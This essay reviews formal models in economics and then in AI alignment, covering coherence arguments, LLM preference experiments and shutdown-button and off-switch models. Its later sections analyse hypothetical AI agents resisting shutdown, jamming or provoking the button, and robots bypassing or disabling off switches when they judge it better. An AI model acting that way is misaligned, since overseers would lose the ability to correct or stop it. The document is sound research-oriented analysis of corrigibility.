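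He looked instead for things that already worked. Colombia's airlines performed better than its roads. He realized that a neglected road only gets bumpier, while a neglected plane may crash, so people have a stronger reason to maintain the plane. He concluded that a country with little industrial experience might do relatively well in industries that don't tolerate mistakes, even if they use advanced machinery, whereas visiting experts usually recommended simple machinery and lots of labour. His claim was testable even though he had reached it without a formal model. Other economists later tested it by comparing how far poor countries lagged behind rich ones in different industries.

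He also opposed the big push, because he had seen Colombian businesses industrialize one step at a time. A new industry might buy enough from its suppliers to make a new factory worthwhile for them, an effect he called a backward linkage. Governments could therefore promote a few industries with strong linkages and let others follow.

The model above can't settle this dispute. Its threshold of a quarter suggests that Hirschman was right to doubt that every industry has to start together. But he cared most about which industries come first, and the model can't answer that because all 100 of its goods are alike. Someone who had only the model might never think to ask which industries come first.

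But linkages also illustrate Krugman's complaint. In Hirschman's definition, a linkage matters when it makes a supplier's market large enough for efficient production. Some of his followers forgot about scale and counted how many industries buy from each other. Krugman mentions an American who wanted the government to support any industry that buys from or sells to many others, which describes nearly every industry. A model would have made the requirement of scale harder to forget. Hirschman admits that planners struggled to turn linkages into a practical rule for choosing investments.

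He is also amused that after rejecting everyone else's theories, he left Colombia with "a triumphant paradigm of my own". He had believed that poor countries were special because they needed pressure to use their hidden resources, but he later gave up that claim because other economists had found the same need in rich countries.

### How little rational consumers guarantee

While development economists were struggling to build models, other theorists had an impressive one, general equilibrium theory, and were finding out how little it implied. The theory describes all the markets in an economy at once. Each consumer starts with some goods and trades them at market prices for the bundle she likes best. An equilibrium is a set of prices at which people want to buy exactly as much of everything as there is. In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu proved that, under ideal conditions, every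 such equilibrium is efficient, meaning nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

To predict anything from this, economists would like to know that there is only one equilibrium and that prices move towards it. *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (Toda and Walsh, 2024) gives a simple example in which neither is true. Ann and Bob each have one unit of tea and one of coffee. Ann weights tea at 10 per cent and coffee at 90 per cent, and Bob does the opposite. Before weighting, both get utility x − x²/4 from x units of a good, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

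Let p be the price of coffee in units of tea. The condition that people want exactly the available amounts reduces to

(p − 1)(9p² − 32p + 9) = 0

so the markets clear at three prices, about 0.31, 1 and 3.25. At a price of 1, Bob sells Ann 0.8 units of coffee. At 3.25, coffee is so expensive that Ann buys only about 0.29 units. Normally we would expect a glut. But the high price also makes Bob richer, since he sells coffee, so he keeps about 0.51 units more for himself. This *income effect* exactly cancels the fall in Ann's demand.

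The equilibrium at a price of 1 is unstable. If coffee becomes slightly more expensive, people want more of it than there is, and the price keeps rising until it reaches 3.25. If Ann and Bob instead had logarithmic utility, 1 would be the only equilibrium.

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu proved in the early 1970s that such behaviour can be almost arbitrarily strange. At any given prices, *excess demand* is how much more of each good people want than there is. If everyone is rational in the usual sense, total excess demand must change continuously with prices and depend only on relative prices. Its total value must be zero, because people can spend only what they earn. Debreu showed that nothing else follows. For any pattern with these properties, we can invent an economy that produces it, with no more consumers than goods, as long as no price is too close to zero. *Walrasian equilibria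 are almost always finite in number* (2025) shows that this result doesn't extend in the obvious way to all positive prices.

Savage's axioms restrict what one person can choose, but most of the corresponding restrictions on consumers disappear when we add up their demands. *Still Dead After All These Years* (Ackerman 1999) describes a proof by Kirman and Koch that total demand can follow almost any pattern even if everyone has identical preferences, as long as their incomes differ. A result by Donald Saari implies that adding a single good can destabilize an economy whose smaller parts were all stable.

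Ackerman thinks economists have not faced up to this. They often say a government could redistribute wealth and then leave markets to reach an efficient result. But if there are several equilibria, the markets may reach the wrong one, and if the right one is unstable, they may not stay there. He mentions a graduate textbook that proves the theorem and, a few pages later, tells students that economics is mainly about equilibrium and less about how things change.

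Many economists defend the theory by adding assumptions that the theorem doesn't cover. If they could defend it only by ignoring the theorem, that would be lock-in. Toda and Walsh list limits on how sharply the value of extra consumption falls, on how tastes and wealth vary together, and on the number of goods or people. More recently, *Equilibrium Stability and Uniqueness with a Large Number of Commodities* (Wang, 2026) proved that having many goods can help. In its model, the goods are consumption at different dates. If consumers are patient and their tastes are varied enough, they have so many ways to switch between goods that switching outweighs the income effects, and there is only one equilibrium.

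Such assumptions are useful if somebody checks them. Ackerman complained in 1999 that nobody had made a convincing case that the known ones were realistic. But we would not know they are needed if theorists had not worked out what the original assumptions imply. Herbert Scarf had already described an economy with three people and three goods whose prices never settle down in 1960. A single example could be dismissed as a special case, but this became much harder after the general proofs of the 1970s.

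### Mathiness

Mathematics can also make it harder to see that something is missing. In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), Paul Romer accused several leading economists of "mathiness", a style that mixes words and symbols but leaves the connection between them loose. In the terms used earlier, this is partly a problem of faithfulness and partly one of fit.

Romer's example of good practice is Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth. Solow linked the word "capital" to a variable in his equations, and the variable to machines and buildings that people can count. By contrast, a 2010 paper by McGrattan and Prescott introduced an input called "location", which has no unit of measurement. They assumed that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as a five-year-old.

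Another example is a pair of growth models by Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll. In one, growth settles at a positive rate. In the other, growth eventually reaches the same rate, but only after new knowledge begins to arrive, which may take extremely long. They argued that nobody could tell the models apart by observation. But if the wait is a million years, an economist who measures growth after 100 years would see it if the first model were right and almost none if the second were. The claim is true only if we let time run to infinity before making new knowledge arbitrarily rare.

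Even in a simple formula, an ordinary word can have two meanings that give very different results. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman wrote that if growth halves and the saving rate stays the same, a country's wealth doubles relative to its income. This is correct if "saving" means what is left after replacing worn-out machines and buildings. Suppose people save 10 per cent in this sense, 3 per cent of wealth wears out each year, and growth falls from 3 to 1.5 per cent. Romer points out that total saving, including replacements, then has to rise from 18 to 25 per cent of income. If total saving stayed at 18 per cent, wealth would rise by only about a third relative to total income.

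Romer worries that readers who can't easily distinguish mathiness from real theory will eventually stop checking either. As evidence, he describes a proof by Lucas that required a ratio to be less than 1, although a formula on the same page implied it was greater. He considers this an ordinary mistake, not mathiness, but is troubled that no colleague or referee noticed it.

Andolfatto (2015, *in after mathiness of discontent*) thought that much of this dispute was about wording. Lucas had written that adding knowledge embodied in books and machines to a model "does not by itself provide an engine of sustained growth". Romer called this false because new kinds of machine do sustain growth in some models. Andolfatto thought that "by itself" could mean "not necessarily", which would make the sentence harmless.

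They also disagreed about price-taking, the assumption that no firm can influence the market price. Romer accused his opponents of treating it as dogma, and argued that under this assumption no firm could keep others from using its ideas. Andolfatto replied that he had used it only for convenience, and that he and Glenn MacDonald had built a price-taking model in which firms could partly keep others from using their ideas. A counterexample like this is a better answer than an argument about Lucas's tone, because other people can check the model.

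In *Mathiness and Academic Identity*, Romer writes that he wants economists to use more mathematics and doesn't object to strange assumptions. He was answering the many readers who thought he was attacking mathematics. He had abandoned his own first growth model, but was glad to have worked through it.

Others accepted the idea but disagreed about where it applies. Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics* collects several responses, including Chris House's view that loose reasoning does little harm if it concerns a side issue. Joshua Gans wanted someone to test whether mathiness was becoming more common, since Romer had given only examples. Brad DeLong supported Romer's criticism of Lucas, but in Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* he defended Piketty and Zucman and accused their critics of mathiness. If two people who agree on the definition can apply it to opposite sides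 of the same debate, the label by itself is less useful than pointing to the exact word or limit that changed its meaning, as Romer did with Lucas and Moll.

### Possible economies and the real one

A model can be useful even if its assumptions are unrealistic, so realism doesn't separate the gains from the losses. The big push model has no machines, banks or foreign trade, and the economy of Ann and Bob has two people in it. Both are useful because they show what *could* happen. One made-up economy, even if it doesn't resemble a real country, is enough to refute the claim that rational firms always adopt a better technology, or that rational consumers always produce a single stable price.

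A model has to fit the facts much better before we can use it to say what *does* happen. The Marshall Plan's forecasts and the targets the World Bank wanted for Colombia were claims of this kind, and Hirschman had good reason to distrust them. Economists drew a practical conclusion of the same kind when they left economies of scale out of development policy. They had no evidence that small factories in poor countries could be efficient, only models in which scale didn't matter because nobody knew how to include it.

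Economists could have avoided much of this loss without giving up models. They could have kept Rosenstein-Rodan's argument on a list of plausible ideas they couldn't yet model, and collected evidence about factory costs and wages in the meantime. That would also have protected them from the opposite mistake of treating the big push as proven. When economists later modeled the argument, the model showed that they needed to measure those costs and wages.

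## Is a utility maximizer the right model of an advanced AI?

Alignment researchers have predicted that future AI systems will behave as expected utility maximizers. This matters because such a system would, for most utility functions, have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from shutting it down. The case for this prediction is called a coherence argument. According to this argument, an agent that can't be described as maximizing expected utility will sometimes throw away things it wants. A very capable agent wouldn't do that, so it could be described as an expected utility maximizer.

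Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, makes the case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one example, a hospital administrator called Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible. He pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. He could have saved two more lives and kept $900,000. To avoid every mistake of this kind, he has to act as if a life had a consistent price, even if he has no price in mind. He has to accept the options that cost less than that price per life, unless they are too large for his budget, and refuse those that cost more.

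### Paying to keep the same pizza

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a *money pump*, a series of trades that drains money from someone with inconsistent preferences. Suppose a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She has a slice of mushroom pizza and pays the waiter one cent to replace it with pineapple. He then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free, and she accepts each time. She now has the same pizza as before and one cent less, and the waiter can repeat the trades until she runs out of money.

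The philosopher Johan Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that this kind of pump fails if the victim knows which offers are coming. Working backwards from the last offer, the customer sees that she would swap onion for mushroom, so accepting the onion means ending up with mushroom. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she keeps the pineapple. She has paid a cent for a pizza she likes better than the one she had.

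Gustafsson repairs the pump by asking for the money first. The waiter says, "Pay me a cent now and keep your mushroom pizza. If you refuse, I'll offer you onion for it, and if you refuse that, I'll offer you pineapple." At the last offer she would take the pineapple. So at the onion offer she is choosing between onion and pineapple, and would take the onion. Her first choice is therefore between onion and mushroom minus a cent. She prefers mushroom to onion, and a cent doesn't change that, so she pays to keep a pizza she could have kept for free.

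Even this version assumes that the customer knows all the offers in advance, that her preferences don't change during the meal, and that she will pay at least a tiny amount for anything she prefers. She must consider only the options still open and trust herself to choose rationally later. Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to pay for nothing in even one possible situation, however unlikely.

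That last assumption suits a philosopher who wants to know what rationality requires. It is less helpful for predicting AI systems, because an agent with circular preferences loses nothing if nobody ever makes the offers that would exploit them. Katja Grace's 2021 AI Impacts article, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives three ways the argument could still affect real systems. An agent that notices its own waste has a reason to reform, its makers have a reason to select more coherent versions, and coherent agents have an advantage over incoherent competitors. This claim is more plausible than the claim that coherence is inevitable, but the strength of the pressure depends on how much an agent loses in practice from a particular inconsistency.

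### The egg and the wedding album

The pizza example rules out only circular preferences. Expected utility also requires *completeness*, which is part of the ordering axiom. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms all assume completeness.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that alignment researchers have overlooked this requirement. They often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that isn't an expected utility maximizer will follow a *dominated strategy*, one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem show that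 an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility, but they aren't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are complete and transitive.

An agent that always has to choose something can still have incomplete preferences, because it can choose between two options without preferring one or being indifferent. Suppose someone has to pick either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If she still has no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar, she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*.

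A gap can lead to a loss, because her preferences allow her to swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. But they don't require her to make these swaps. Thornley suggests a policy that prevents the loss, under which she never chooses anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she won't accept the egg minus a dollar. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, she can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference.

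Gustafsson gives a more elaborate money-pump argument for completeness. The owner of the egg can pay $1 to end the trading. If she refuses, she can pay $2 to end it. If she refuses again, she can swap the egg for the album. If she refuses that too, she must choose between the egg and the album minus $1. Suppose none of these small sums is enough to make her prefer one item to the other. At the swap, she takes the album, because refusing might leave her with the album minus $1 and can't lead to anything she prefers to the album. So one step earlier, she might either pay the $2 or go on to the album. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost her $2 and can't lead to anything she prefers to the egg minus $1, so if she is cautious, she pays the $1.

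Thornley's policy blocks this pump as well. Once she has refused to pay $1, she won't pay $2, so refusing is safe. Gustafsson would object that the $1 offer is gone by then, and that a rational person ignores options that are no longer available. He may be right about rationality, but an engineer could build an AI that remembers what it has turned down, and such an AI would lose nothing in these trades. Competition that weeds out wasteful systems would then not favor a rival with complete preferences.

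### A utility function for any behaviour

Thornley thinks expected utility requires too much, but another objection is that it rules out too little. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo considers an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent seems to be exploited like the pizza waiter's customer, but if its utility function scores whole histories of the world and not just the city it is in, the round trip may be worth $150 to it.

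We can always find a utility function that an agent's behavior maximizes. We give a score of 1 to every history in which the agent does what it actually did, and 0 to all the others. The same method works for a falling stone. Ngo credits this point to the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. It doesn't contradict Thornley, because a function can fit everything an agent did without fitting its preferences among options it never had to choose between.

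Ngo has three objections to the obvious repair, which is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at each moment. First, no coherence theorem requires this restriction, or requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. Second, the restriction excludes reasonable goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, but the state of the world in any one year may contain no record of whether people read it in other years. Third, nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes back to San Francisco slightly older and with new memories, so strictly speaking its choices never form a circle.

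People ignore such differences because they seem unimportant, but that is their own judgement and doesn't follow from the theorem. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence as a predictor and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is explicitly subjective. He later added a note saying he was no longer sure his two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the general argument.

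The objection shows that "this AI will maximize some utility function" makes no testable prediction until somebody specifies which outcomes matter. Yudkowsky stipulates that Robert cares only about lives saved, so we can count the lives and find the waste.

### Markets without a utility function

John Wentworth found a problem with coherence arguments by considering financial markets. According to these arguments, a system that is hard to exploit should have a utility function, and traders find it extremely hard to pump money out of markets. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he describes asking what a market's utility function is, then coming across a result in economics showing that even an ideal market generally doesn't have one.

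Wentworth's example is a market whose traders together hold 100 Apple and 100 Google shares, then trade with outsiders until they hold 150 of each. The price at which they will trade next depends on how they got there, because different paths leave different traders rich. Wentworth gave no numbers to show this, but suppose Alice always keeps two thirds of her wealth in Apple and one third in Google, and Bob does the opposite. If Alice owns four fifths of the wealth, an Apple share is worth 1.5 Google shares. If Bob owns four fifths, it is worth about 0.67. An outsider who offers one Google share for one Apple share will fail in the first case and succeed in the second. The market holds 150 of each both times, so no utility function of those two totals can produce both results.

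But the outsider can't pump this market. Alice and Bob accept only trades that leave neither of them worse off. If a series of trades returned the market to its original totals minus one share, they would be at least as well off as before with fewer shares. That is impossible if they had already made every trade with each other that could help them.

Wentworth put a similar argument to Nate Soares, who later published a stylized version of their conversation. Soares replied that a market might have consistent preferences about who owns what, even if it has none about the totals. Wentworth answered that the market would still turn down gains that hurt no one. Suppose one deal takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, while another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice blocks the first deal and Bob blocks the second, although together they would give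 Alice two peppers without taking any mushrooms from Bob.

Soares thought sufficiently smart traders would not let this happen. They would accept both deals, and Alice would give Bob a pepper. Even if the rules forbade side payments, they could agree in advance on which deals to accept. Suppose a coin toss decides whether they get an offer that gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, or the reverse. If they promise to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain almost $500,000. Soares admitted that their utility functions don't determine how they should divide the gains, so they also need some shared idea of what is fair.

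Wentworth partly conceded, but noted that the pancreas and the thalamus won't negotiate side deals about energy. Soares agreed that many existing systems are better at avoiding money pumps than at collecting free gains, but he didn't expect this of an AI powerful enough to matter most. The market example therefore refutes the claim that any unexploitable system must have a utility function, but not Soares's prediction, which depends on how well the parts of a future AI could bargain with each other.

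In the interview, Wentworth said he studies ideal agents because he expects real ones to approach the ideal as a limiting case. If a real system that seems to work well doesn't match the mathematics, he takes that as a strong hint that the mathematics is wrong and looks for the assumption that failed.

### Is there a better theory to find?

In 2026 this became a dispute about how well anyone understands agents. In *We are confused about agency*, Cole Wyeth, who works on agent foundations, objects to the slogan in the title, which is common in the field. Wyeth argues that "confused" suggests people lack even the right concepts, when statistics, economics, game theory and several other subjects already supply most of them. Wyeth was about 65 per cent confident that the slogan is wrong. Agency may be like life, which has a few general principles, such as evolution, and many different mechanisms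 that no short theory covers.

One critic replied that the slogan means the field's current theory, expected utility maximization, has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better one exists, not that the field has no theory. Before Einstein, physicists had many accurate equations about space and time but were still confused about both. Wyeth answered that expected utility works "quite well for ideal agents", and that we have no particular reason to expect an elegant theory of bounded agents, those with limited time and computing power. Wyeth added that Einstein had started from a definite puzzle about the speed of light. Wyeth thought AI safety was more like landing on the moon, where people have a specific goal and overcome the obstacles to it.

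Another reader argued that a theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the bounds are removed. Wyeth agreed, but pointed out that this describes what a clean theory would look like without showing that one exists, which seems right. Wyeth's own comparison with biology gave the critics a better reply. A biologist in 1900 knew about evolution but not about the networks through which genes regulate one another, and had no way of knowing how much was missing. So the feeling that existing concepts are nearly sufficient is weak evidence that they are.

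The two sides disagreed less about alignment. Wyeth accepted that researchers lack the concepts they need for it, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it, and wanted them to work on those concepts directly. A critic thought this was impossible without a deeper theory of minds, because an AI that modifies itself might discard whatever property the researchers had studied. Neither described an observation that would settle the matter. Wyeth's defence of expected utility is also narrower than it sounds, because it concerns ideal agents. Any real system will have limited computing power, so applying the theory to one requires a further argument.

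### Do more capable systems behave more coherently?

The best evidence that language models behave like utility maximizers comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 23 models chose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choice. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of the prizes, as expected utility requires. When they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

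This is evidence against the view that models' stated preferences are just noise, but it is much weaker evidence for completeness. Mazeika and colleagues told the models to answer only "A" or "B", so the answers could not reveal a preferential gap. They treated decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that often hesitates might be either indifferent or unable to compare the options. Adding a small bonus to one option, as in Thornley's test with the egg, could help distinguish the two, because the bonus should end the hesitation if the model is indifferent.

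One of their results points the other way. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, and found that GPT-4o discounted the future along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to. The hyperbolic fit improved with scale. Suppose a model divides a sum by 1 plus the number of months it has to wait. It would take $1,000 now over $1,500 in a month, which it values at $750. But it would prefer $1,500 in thirteen months (about $107) to $1,000 in twelve (about $77). If it applied the same rule a year later, it would switch to the $1,000, and someone could charge it a fee for each such switch. The curve implies this, but the experiment didn't offer such trades.

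In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion with a different measure. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into bias (the same mistake every time) and variance (scatter between attempts). Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but all of it comes from variance. They defined *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

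Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose in every frontier model they tested as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern also appeared when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the tendency of harder questions to require longer reasoning doesn't fully explain it. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

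Critics objected to that step. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper shifts from the technical meaning of "incoherence" to the ordinary one. Suppose, for example, that a better model reduces squared bias from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1. Both kinds of error fall, but its error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The Hot Mess paper acknowledges that a model can have lower error and a higher score, and one version of it uses the term "error-incoherence" where the conference abstract has just "incoherence". *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment leaves the conclusion underdetermined. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a single number hides failures with different causes and remedies.

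The measure also doesn't test for a utility function. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle makes coherent errors, but that doesn't mean it prefers that date. An agent with a fixed goal might also pursue it differently each time. The two studies can therefore both be right, since one compares stated preferences and the other examines repeated mistakes. Neither tested whether an AI keeps the same preferences through weeks of work, and stronger models have been released since.

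### What the theorem left in the notation

After Thornley's post appeared, Rohin Shah replied with a coherence theorem of his own, which has a two-line proof. It concerns an agent that, for any two possible worlds, names the amount of money it would pay to move from one to the other. If nobody can money-pump the agent, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it rules out only circular preferences and doesn't show that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah had already pointed out that the theorem assumes completeness without listing it as an assumption. The agent names an amount for every pair of worlds, so the notation can't represent a gap in its preferences.

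By the end, Shah and Thornley agreed about the mathematics but not about whether alignment researchers had made a serious mistake. Shah thought that any plain-English summary of a theorem has to omit some conditions, and that he and others had already made the important criticism in different words: one has to argue separately that an AI will have goals at all. Thornley thought that omitting the conditions had misled people for more than a decade. Yudkowsky's essay supports both of them. He admits in a footnote that it contains no actual coherence theorems, only intuitive arguments that such theorems ought to exist. But readers are more likely to remember the main text's "All roads lead to Rome".

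Thornley has the better case, because completeness is a substantive assumption. Leaving it unstated makes it seem that every capable agent must be a utility maximizer, which discourages people from trying to design one that isn't. The formal work still helped, because it listed completeness among von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Without that list, Thornley could not have identified the missing assumption, and informal argument would have struggled to expose it.

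The utility-maximizer model is a good way to find waste when people agree on the outcomes and can compare them, as in Robert's hospital, and it is a reasonable ideal case for theorists. People were misled when they used it as a forecast, because they took a theorem about agents that satisfy certain axioms as evidence that future AI systems would satisfy them. It takes experiments to find out whether a particular AI has gaps in its preferences and whether its training removes them.

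## What did formal models of shutdown and power-seeking show?

An expected utility maximizer would usually have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can do little to achieve its goal once it is off. Some researchers have looked for mathematical ways to remove this reason, and others have tried to prove how common it is.

### The shutdown button

Corrigibility got its name in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced a workshop paper on the problem. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use the word for an AI system that goes along with its creators' attempts to fix what they see as its faults, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. They studied a small part of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have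 written a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

1. shuts down if someone presses the button
2. has no reason to prevent this
3. has no reason to cause it
4. makes sure that any systems it builds also obey the button
5. otherwise pursues U_N.

The obvious method is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 for completing its task and c for shutting down after a press, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 5 + 0.5c. If it can jam the button by giving up 1 unit of utility, it gets 9, so it jams the button whenever c is below 8. If it can provoke the programmers into pressing the button, it gets c, so it does that whenever c is above 10. The safe range is therefore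 from 8 to 10, and it shrinks towards c = 10 as the utility lost by jamming falls to zero. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both results, and warned that an agent with too large a reward for shutting down might deliberately do harm to get people to press the button.

They then tried a technique called utility indifference, developed by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, which adjusts the reward automatically. If someone presses the button, the agent gets U_S plus a correction f, which depends on its first action a:

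f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Whatever the agent does first, it now expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. The proofs show that it shuts down if someone does, and that it won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. But they also show that before any press, it acts exactly like a U_N maximizer that is certain nobody will press the button.

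This has two bad consequences. First, an agent that writes software for construction machinery won't accept even a tiny delay to make the machinery obey the button, however dangerous the machinery would be otherwise. Second, the agent may arrange for the button to be pressed when things go badly for it. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10. The correction makes the pressed case worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids the problem with the machinery, but the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

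Soares and colleagues found these failures themselves and published them alongside the proposal. The mathematics also exposed a conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements, which look compatible in words. An agent that pursues U_N perfectly until someone presses the button can't also spend time on keeping its machinery easy to stop. Somebody has to decide how much time the agent should spend on this, because without a limit it might use enormous resources checking and rechecking that it can shut down. Soares and colleagues didn't expect anyone to install the method in a real machine, and they thought the eventual theory of corrigibility would probably "look nothing like" their framework, which makes their work a good example of early formalization without premature commitment.

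The list of requirements has lasted longer than the method. Nayebi (2026) restates it as a formal definition of corrigibility, while *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports little progress since 2015 on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proved three theorems which suggest that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something else to do so. He uses the theorems to guide the search for solutions, since a designer can look for a condition that the agent need not satisfy.

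The balancing problem also recurs in a toy model from *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), in which a "child" agent learns to care for others under a "mother" that can interrupt its rewards. If the child can switch the mother off, it does so when the reward for care is less than about 0.82 times its own reward. This is the same difficulty as setting c too low.

### A robot that isn't sure what people want

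*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility but doesn't know exactly what the human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. The human knows which it is and always decides correctly.

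| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse for the robot than its other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from the press and gain nothing by waiting.

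Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The robot gets the benefit of a good action only if the human correctly allows it, and suffers the harm of a bad one if the human wrongly allows it. Waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 10 × e = 8 − 10e

so it is better than acting only if e is below 0.2. In general, if the robot thinks the action is good with a probability p above one half, it waits only if e is less than 1 − p. In other words, it defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99 per cent sure would ignore anyone who makes mistakes more than 1 per cent of the time.

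Sometimes a robot shouldn't let a person switch it off. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. They worked out how human error affects the robot's choice, but only for one kind of noise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called their assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic, and solved the game for arbitrary beliefs and errors.

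Making the robot less certain about what the human wants strengthens its reason to wait, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful. They also pointed out that the robot in their game can learn about the human's wishes only from the off switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, use those sources to learn what the human wants, and then decide for itself.

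Even a human who never makes a careless mistake may know less than the robot about the proposed action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting a user's files. The code works with either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, but only the assistant knows which, and only the user knows which version is running. Running the newer code on the older system crashes the computer, for a payoff of −5. Suppose that matching code has a payoff of 3 and that running the older code on the newer system has a payoff of −1. If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 says no, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative, and a user with version 2.0 says yes. The expected payoff is 0.5. It rises to 1.25 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So even when both sides want the same thing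 and reason perfectly, the best policy can involve bypassing the off switch.

### Neth's reply

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) challenges three assumptions behind the theorem. The first is that the robot maximizes expected utility. Some rival theories let an agent give extra weight to the worst outcome, and such an agent may refuse free information because it might be misleading. The second is that the robot is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating takes too much computation in many realistic problems, and a sensible machine would allow for errors in its updating. The third is that the robot has perfect access to what people want. People may lie about what they want, even to themselves, and the robot may mishear them.

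Neth tests the third assumption with an assistant called Rob that is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, Rob can ask first and book only in the 90 per cent of cases where the value is positive. The average value in those cases is 45, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, this falls to 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε is above about 1.2 per cent.

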